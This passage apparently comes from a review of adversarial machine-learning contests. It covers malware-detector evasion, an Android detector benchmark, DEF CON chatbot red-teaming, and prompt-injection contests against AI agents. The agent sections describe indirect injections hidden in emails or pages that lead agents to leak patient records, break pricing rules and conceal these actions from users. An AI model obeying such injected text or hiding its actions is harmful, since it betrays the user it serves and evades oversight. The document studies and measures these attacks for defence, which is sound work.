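Some attackers also knew more about their targets than others. The two leading attackers were also the two leading defenders. CUJO AI did not consider this a coincidence, because each knew how one of the six detectors worked. After the 2020 contest, it had advised future attackers to enter the defender track for this reason. For attackers who had entered a detector, the contest was therefore partly a white-box test rather than a purely black-box one.

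### False alarms on ordinary programs

The 1% limit was less effective than it appeared. After the 2020 contest, SECRET reported that the detectors had labelled most files from the Windows system folder as malware, which would make them impractical. It asked the organisers to check for false alarms at every stage. Kaspersky later submitted Notepad, Paint, 7-Zip, PuTTY and many Windows system files to the 2021 detectors, which often flagged them. The winning detector, by the Paraná team that had raised the problem, flagged most of the clean files Kaspersky tried.

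Kaspersky suspected that the harmless files in the organisers' hidden test set may have come from EMBER, as the contestants' harmless training files had. If so, a detector could pass the test by learning what EMBER's harmless files look like, and still flag other harmless programs. Kaspersky recommended adding more harmless files to the test.

The Paraná team's 2020 detector illustrates the incentive. The team set it to label a file harmless only when it estimated at least an 80% probability that the file was harmless, instead of the standard threshold of just over 50%. Ceschin and colleagues report that this lowered the false positive rate from 8.5% to under 0.1%. That cannot be right if "false positive" has its usual meaning of a harmless file flagged as malware. The stricter rule flags every file that the standard rule flags, and some others too, so false positives can only increase or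 stay the same. The figures would make sense if they described malware that the detector let through.

Once a detector had qualified, lowering its false positive rate further did not help it in the contest, while flagging more files made it harder to evade. The 1% limit on false positives is also generous for a product. If a company's computers encountered 10,000 new harmless programs and 10 malicious ones in a day, a detector that barely qualified would raise about 100 false alarms and catch about nine of the malicious programs. More than 90% of its warnings would be wrong.

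These complaints weaken the defenders' results more than the attackers'. A detector that flags too many files as malicious is harder to evade, so the successful evasions remain impressive. But a low evasion rate may only mean that the detector flags almost everything it has not seen before.

### Expert knowledge and layered products

Quiring and colleagues raised a different objection, judging that most of the attacks drew on expert knowledge of malware and did not target the machine learning. After its own attempt with adversarial machine learning, Kaspersky similarly concluded that simple changes by people who understood malware had won, and that these changes often required no knowledge of the model or its training data. Ceschin and colleagues find this simplicity concerning because it puts evasion within reach of ordinary criminals.

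Both sides describe the same attacks but disagree about the purpose of the contest. A company testing whether attackers can beat its detector has no reason to care which discipline their methods come from. Researchers who want to understand adversarial examples learn less from these attacks, because hiding one program inside another can also defeat a static detector that doesn't use machine learning.

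Endgame's answer to any evasion of a single model was that products do not rely on one. With enough work, attackers can get past any individual component, so a vendor should use several layers and catch at a later one what an earlier one missed. CUJO AI ran a small test on real products after the 2020 contest, using VirusTotal, a service that scans a file with many antivirus engines. It uploaded ten of the original files and several altered versions:

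| Version of the ten files | Average share of engines that flagged them |
|---|---|
| Original | 79% |
| With sections of meaningless data added | 65% |
| Altered by the contest winners | 62% |
| Packed as a self-extracting archive with WinRAR | 53% |

The winning attack therefore had some effect on products its makers had not targeted. But an ordinary archiving program had a greater effect, so the test does not show that skill at evading the contest models is especially useful against products. The sample was tiny, and CUJO AI noted that VirusTotal comparisons have known limitations. Ceschin and Botacin report that five products, including CrowdStrike, Cylance and Elastic, flagged the originals of two of their altered files. Three of the five missed one altered file, and four missed the other.

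A scan of this kind cannot show whether the product would have stopped the malware once it ran. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, built a layered detector to study that question, because vendors keep theirs secret. It compares a file with known signatures, then applies a static model, and finally runs uncertain files in an emulator and classifies their behaviour. With $p$ for the static model's estimate that a file is malicious and $\delta$ for a small threshold, the system decides as follows:

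$$p \le \delta:\ \text{harmless}, \qquad \delta < p < 1-\delta:\ \text{run the file}, \qquad p \ge 1-\delta:\ \text{malicious}.$$

This saves time, since running a file takes several seconds, but an attacker who gets the static model to classify a file as harmless with enough confidence avoids the behavioural layer. Ponte and colleagues found that attackers who knew more about the layers evaded the whole system more effectively, and that the filtering that saved computing time also made the system less robust. Endgame was right that evading one model is different from evading a product, but how much the extra layers help depends on which files the product sends to them.

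### The Android contest of 2025

The Robust Android Malware Detection Competition took place in 2025 at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Its organisers, Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues of the University of Cagliari, wanted to measure how easily small deliberate changes to malware fool detectors and how much accuracy detectors lose as programs evolve. Contestants submitted only detectors. The organisers supplied the attacks and used the same procedure on every detector, so the ranking did not depend on which attackers took part.

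*DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes the three tracks. In Track 1, the attack altered each app's list of features, whose 1,461,078 entries recorded such things as the permissions the app requests and the network addresses in its code. The attack program had access to the features and unlimited access to the detector's confidence score. It tried combinations of changes, kept those that lowered the score and recombined them, up to a limit of 25, 50 or 100 changes. To qualify, a detector could flag at most 1% of 5,000 harmless apps. The winner was the detector that caught the most malware at the 100-change limit.

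| Detector | No attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust (winner) | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% |
| SecSVM (baseline) | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| SVM-CB | 75.4% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| C-PCT | 59.6% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| DREBIN (baseline) | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

DeepTrust uses neural networks in sequence. If the first is confident that an app is malicious, its verdict stands. Otherwise, the decision passes to a network with different training. An attack that follows the confidence score may therefore make progress against one network and then face another. The attack program did not know about this arrangement, yet DeepTrust detected only 19.9% of the malware. It may detect even less against an attacker who knows its design, since the winning denoiser at NIPS 2017 failed once attackers knew how it worked.

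In Track 2, the attack program made up to 100 changes to the apps themselves and had no information about the model or its features. C-PCT led the official entries with a detection rate of 35.8%. DeepTrust was not an official entry in this track, but its developers measured a rate of 77.7%, almost the same as without an attack. That is much higher than its 19.9% in Track 1, which again suggests that attacks on feature lists can exaggerate what an attacker can do to a working program, although the attack program in Track 2 also had less information.

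Track 3 tested detectors on newer apps, without any attack. Contestants trained their detectors on apps from 2017 to 2019, and the organisers tested them on four sets from 2020 to 2022. The organisers ranked detectors by their F1 score over time, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of warnings that were correct. The DREBIN baseline came first with 0.793, ahead of DeepTrust with 0.782. DREBIN had caught nothing after 100 changes in Track 1, so a detector can work well on newer apps and still fail against a deliberate attack.

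This contest corrected several of MLSEC's faults. All detectors faced the same attack, and the harmless test apps were newer than the training data, which made it harder to pass by memorising one dataset. But a false positive rate below 1% still mattered only in breaking ties. The check on altered apps in Track 2 was also weaker than MLSEC's sandbox comparison. The organisers kept changes they could apply without damaging the app file or causing an error when rebuilding it.

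### EXE-Bench, 2026

For Windows, a benchmark now does some of what the defender track was meant to do. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026), in *EXE-Bench*, trained 30 static detectors on the same 2017 data from EMBER and scored each between 0 and 1 on four measures. Accuracy, $P$, is the F1 score on other files from EMBER. Ageing, $T$, is the F1 score on programs dated between 2019 and 2022. Robustness, $R$, is the average detection rate as attackers change more and more bytes. Speed is $I = e^{-t}$, where $t$ is the average time in seconds to reach a verdict on an ordinary processor. The overall score is the plain average,

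$$S = \frac{P + T + R + I}{4}.$$

| Detector | Accuracy | Ageing | Robustness | Speed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER decision trees | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| BBDnn, a network that reads a file's first 100 KB | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| ResNet18, an image classifier applied to files | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

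These detectors are almost equal in accuracy but differ on the other measures, and the image classifier fails against even the weakest attacks. The ageing scores address Kaspersky's complaint about the hidden test set. The EMBER model's F1 score falls from 0.99 on files from its own dataset to 0.78 on later files from another source, at the same threshold. MLSEC's five-second limit was pass or fail, whereas speed is scored here, and a detector that took five seconds would get 0.007.

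The overall ranking depends on weighting the four measures equally. When Ponte and colleagues left out speed, one detector rose from 22nd place to 4th. BBDnn's robustness may be partly accidental, because attackers often added content beyond the part of the file that it reads.

The EMBER model came first in this benchmark, but the EMBER baseline had come last in the 2020 defender track, where attackers evaded it 94% of the time. Much of the difference comes from the attacks used. EXE-Bench used automated methods that overwrite an unused header or insert extra content, with up to 500 queries for each file, and it excluded packed programs from the robustness test. MLSEC's contestants could put the malware inside a different program, and the EMBER model had little defence against that. The benchmark makes detectors easier to compare and measures how they age, but its robustness scores cover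 only the attacks its developers chose to automate.

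## DEF CON events and the red teaming of chatbots and agents, 2022 to 2026

The AI Village is a community of hackers and data scientists who teach people about the use and abuse of AI in security and privacy. It holds events at DEF CON and hosted the announcement of MLSEC every year the contest ran. Its *Generative Red Team Recap* describes participation in MLSEC as excellent but not broad, because contestants had to know both machine learning and reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions). From 2022 on, the Village's own events drew far more people.

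### Puzzles on Kaggle, 2022

In 2022 the AI Village and a security team from the chip company NVIDIA put 22 puzzles on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. The month-long contest offered $25,000 in prizes and drew more than 3,000 people from over 70 countries, according to NVIDIA's *Improving Machine Learning Security Skills at a DEF CON Competition*. Each solved puzzle earned a "flag" worth a set number of points. This format needs no judge because a computer can compare each answer with the stored solution.

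MLSEC covered only evasion, while these puzzles also included attacks that extract information about a model's training data or tamper with that data. In one puzzle, contestants queried an image classifier to find out which images its makers had trained it on. The correct images spelled "D3FC0N". Some contestants changed pixels at random until they found the images, and others tried characters from a public dataset they thought the makers might have used.

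In the Crop2 puzzle, contestants received an image-cropping model that the organisers had trained on a doctored example, and had to reconstruct that example from more than 800 billion possibilities. Nobody solved it during the contest. Afterwards, the organisers hinted that the colours came from the default palettes of a common plotting tool. This cut the possibilities to hundreds of thousands, and a contestant found the answer within hours. Solving the puzzle depended mainly on guessing how the organisers had made it. Contests like this teach and test skills, but they can't reveal an unknown weakness in a product, because someone has to prepare every solution in advance.

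### The chatbot challenge of 2023

At the same convention, the AI Village let visitors try image generators. One visitor typed "good nurses" and got sexual images. The organisers saw this as typical of the biggest risk with such models, that they may do something harmful even when nobody is attacking them. They began planning a public red-teaming event, in which people attack a system with its makers' permission. They later switched the event from images to text because disturbing images affect people more strongly.

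After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, people publicised its failures widely, and the AI companies lost interest in an event that would expose more of them. By the end of January 2023, the organisers had decided to cancel. A trial with college students in March and support from the White House brought the companies back, and the event went ahead.

The Generative Red Team challenge took place at DEF CON in August 2023. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reports 2,244 participants and lists the model makers as Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that contestants had 50 minutes to attempt 21 tasks and did not know whose model they were using.

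The tasks fell into four groups: factual errors, bias, misdirection and cybersecurity. According to the summary of the organisers' report, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the most successful approaches, such as asking for a story, were hard to tell apart from ordinary use. Models also tended to agree with users who spoke with authority, even when the users were wrong. The report concludes that people with no bad intentions may steer a model towards a false or biased answer by accident. This has no parallel in MLSEC, where disguising malware from a detector had to be deliberate. The report also found that the models usually matched the harmfulness of the user's message, calmed the exchange in a few cases, and did not radicalise users who wrote aggressively.

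These findings describe the eight models as a group and cannot be used to rank them. The published conversations do not identify the companies. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied systems with extra filters. Some of the report's authors worked for Cohere and Google, whose models were tested, though the report describes the analysis as independent.

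The organisers had tested their grading in July at Howard University, where participants generated about 10,000 answers in an hour and submitted a few hundred. Keeping up required about one grader for every five participants. One person could sort the submissions, but final grades needed several people, and the organiser who wrote the AI Village's account lacked the cultural background to grade some submissions. At DEF CON, accepted conversations averaged 8.68 turns, compared with 10.29 for all conversations. Accepted conversations were shorter than rejected ones in 15 of 20 challenges, and the other five were more subjective tasks.

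### Documented flaws in 2024

The second Generative Red Team event, in August 2024, used a single model, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, with a separate model, WildGuard, to filter harmful requests and answers. Contestants had to show that the system's general behaviour conflicted with its model card, the document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers deliberately filled the card with claims the system could not meet.

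A single bad answer is weak evidence against a claim of this kind. One claim on the card was that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. Suppose that it fails on exactly 5% of such questions, independently of one another. The probability of at least one failure in $n$ questions is then

$$1 - 0.95^n,$$

which is 64% for 20 questions. A contestant who reported one failure would have shown nothing that the card did not already admit. Four or more failures in 20 would happen only about 1.6% of the time, so that result would count against the card, unless the contestant had picked the 20 questions from a longer list. The event's software recorded every prompt and answer, which made such picking visible.

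Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 set aside. A panel from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, a safety-science organisation, judged whether the problem in each report was important, well supported and in conflict with the model card. The panel sent most reports back at the first stage. Many contestants had submitted a single jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, because security researchers are used to proving a vulnerability with one working example.

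During the event, the panel added a $50 prize for interesting single prompts and kept the $500 prize for systematic failures. Contestants then mass-produced jailbreaks to collect $50 each, so the panel stopped paying for single jailbreaks at the end of the first day. McGregor and colleagues still consider the small prize useful. One security engineer started with single jailbreaks, went on to document systematic failures and earned $2,350 in total.

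The prize for the best single report went to Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* explains how he asked the model to summarise laws that do not exist, which it readily did. He had eight such prompts, but the judges required 20 for the larger prize. The organisers then added a warning about professional advice to the model card, which had lacked one. McGregor and colleagues mention that other documentation, which contestants had not seen, already ruled out legal advice.

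The organisers also discovered during the event that they had made the filter more permissive than intended. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of blocking the answer. This made jailbreaks easier, and many of the reports reflected this setup. A result for a model may therefore not apply to a product that combines the same model with different safeguards.

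Judging the reports took a lot of expert work. Some required legal knowledge, and for others the panel had to find out whether a chemical formula was dangerous. Automated scoring tools were more confusing than useful. On the second day the organisers required all submissions to be in English, because the judges had difficulty with Japanese and Korean. This made judging more reliable but ruled out attacks that switched between languages, which had earned Shea-Blymyer his first prize.

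CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) welcomed the greater rigour but found no agreement on what red teaming measures or which failures it should look for. Statistics do not settle either question. For example, Shea-Blymyer asked whether a model card should change if the model refused only 90% of toxic questions about left-handed people. An attacker can always look for a narrower group of questions on which a model does worse than its average.

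For DEF CON 2025, the AI Village planned a third event at which participants would improve the tests themselves, because AI companies had found the earlier results difficult to use at scale. The Village later announced in *Generative Red Team 3* that the event would run online. Its page on the series lists no results for the event and no later events. Google and Airbus held a contest at DEF CON 2025, but participants used AI to help with security tasks rather than attacking it (Bursztein and Tishchenko, 2025, *Accelerating adoption of AI for cybersecurity at DEF CON 33*).

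### Contests against AI agents

The largest attack contests of this period took place online and targeted agents, systems in which a language model uses tools to send emails, edit files or buy things. They focused mainly on prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in an AI system's input to make the system follow the attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect if the attacker hides the text in material the agent reads while working for someone else, such as an email or web page.

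*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a challenge that the security company Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Contestants attacked AI agents that had simulated tools and explicit rules. One agent acted as a medical clerk with the records of 100 patients, and contestants had to make it reveal another patient's data. Gray Swan paid prizes to 161 people from a pool of $171,800.

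*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller contest with $20,000 in prizes. Its organisers wanted to test published defences against prompt injection, and contestants did not know whether a defence was in place. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes another Gray Swan contest, in which the attack also had to stay hidden from the user.

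| Contest | Participants | Targets | Result | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan agent challenge, spring 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 22 models, 44 scenarios | Over 62,000 successes in about 1.8 million attempts | AI, with human experts for appeals |
| Human contest in *The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025 | Over 500 | 10 models and 5 defences, 40 challenges | Contestants beat every challenge | Automatic check of the environment, with people for appeals |
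| Gray Swan indirect injection contest, late 2025 | 464 | 13 models, 41 scenarios | 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts | Automatic check of actions, plus an AI judge of the agent's reply |

As with MLSEC's figures for 2021, the success rates depend on what the organisers count as an attempt. For the spring challenge, Zou and colleagues give an average of 12.7% per user session, with 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones. The totals in the table give a rate of about 3.4% per attempt. In the later contest, 3.2% of attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8% of the 67,634 attacks that contestants chose to submit for judging after seeing the agent's response.

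Comparisons between models in the same contest are more informative. In the indirect injection contest, the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants found at least one working attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, which could easily be due to chance. They attribute more of the difference between models to how each company trains them.

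The human contest's rates are harder to interpret. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 9.3% of the time without a defence and 23.8% of the time with a filter called PromptGuard. The filter probably did not make the agent easier to attack. The organisers awarded more points for shorter attacks, so contestants who had found a working attack had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, and each success raised the rate. Whether anyone succeeded at all is a better measure here. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that Nasr and colleagues also gave to an automated attack program, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. However, this compares hundreds of people with a single run of the program. The best individual among those who tried all 29 scenarios succeeded in about 75%.

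Contestants in the indirect injection contest could not inspect the models, but they saw the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take, which is more than real attackers usually know. The organisers had also asked companies to switch off their filters. Both choices made attacks easier than they would be against a real product, and Dziemian and colleagues describe their attack success rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to one turn.

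*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by CAISI, a US government institute that helped analyse the data, argues that contests are useful because attackers, unlike fixed tests, keep adapting to new defences. The companies have since replaced the models in these contests. Gray Swan has repeated the indirect injection contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) of the AI company Reflection. The same report announces a three-week public contest against agents as companies offer them, whose targets would be closer to products than those in any earlier contest.

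### Judging by people, models and environments

Whether a chatbot's answer is harmful depends on its meaning, and sometimes on who is asking and in which country. In 2024, a panel of experts spent two days judging 200 reports. The spring challenge had 1.8 million attempts, too many to judge by hand, so it used AI judges. Nasr and colleagues warn that such judges can be unreliable because they are also machine-learning models, which adversarial examples can fool. A contestant might then win by deceiving the judge without affecting the agent. Dziemian and colleagues reduced this risk by removing the attacker's text from the transcript before the AI judge read it.

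An agent's actions leave a record that a program can check. If the attacker wants the agent to send an email to a certain address, the program looks for that email. A program can check other goals only in part. In one scenario of the spring challenge, contestants had to make a sales agent sell at least 1,250 vials of insulin for $350 or more each, although the law in the scenario capped the price at $35. The agent also had to raise the price deliberately to maximise profits. A program can verify the quantity and the price, but deciding whether the agent had that motive requires judgement.

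Automatic checks also make mistakes. Nasr and colleagues found that theirs sometimes failed, and had people review the results that contestants appealed. Appeals mostly correct wrongful rejections, since contestants have little reason to report a success they didn't earn. The fault that put the wrong person first in MLSEC 2020 gave undeserved credit, so appeals would probably not have uncovered it.

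The human contest had a condition that looks like MLSEC's functionality rule. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the attacker's task and also finished the user's own. If $\tau$ is the record of what the agent did, $H(\tau)$ is 1 when it carried out the harmful action, and $U(\tau)$ is 1 when it completed the user's task, a successful attack required

$$H(\tau) \cdot U(\tau) = 1.$$

MLSEC's score had the same form, with one factor for the malware's behaviour and another for whether the detector flagged it. In MLSEC the attacker's program had to keep working, whereas in this contest the victim's task did.

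The functionality rule matters more to MLSEC than the condition on the user's task does to the agent contest. Without the rule, MLSEC would have rewarded files that crash and harm nobody. If the agent contest dropped its condition, it would also count cases in which an agent sent private data to the attacker and then failed to write the summary that the user wanted, but the attacker would still have the data. Nasr and colleagues left this condition out of their main results to make them comparable with the automated attacks, and those results are still meaningful.

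The closer equivalent of the functionality rule is therefore $H$, the check that the harmful action took place. The condition on the user's task is more like MLSEC's other requirement, that the detector must not notice the malware, because a user who gets the expected result has less reason to suspect anything. But completing the task is only indirect evidence of concealment, since an agent can finish it and still mention the strange email it sent. In most scenarios, the indirect injection contest tested concealment directly by having an AI judge read the agent's final reply.

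That requirement greatly affected the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those cases also passed the AI judge's check, which gives the published rate of 8.5%. Only 23.7% of Claude Opus 4.5's harmful actions passed, so its published rate of 0.5% implies that it carried out the action in roughly 2% of attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro was about eight times as vulnerable as Claude Opus 4.5 when judged by actions alone, and 17 times as vulnerable when concealment was also required.
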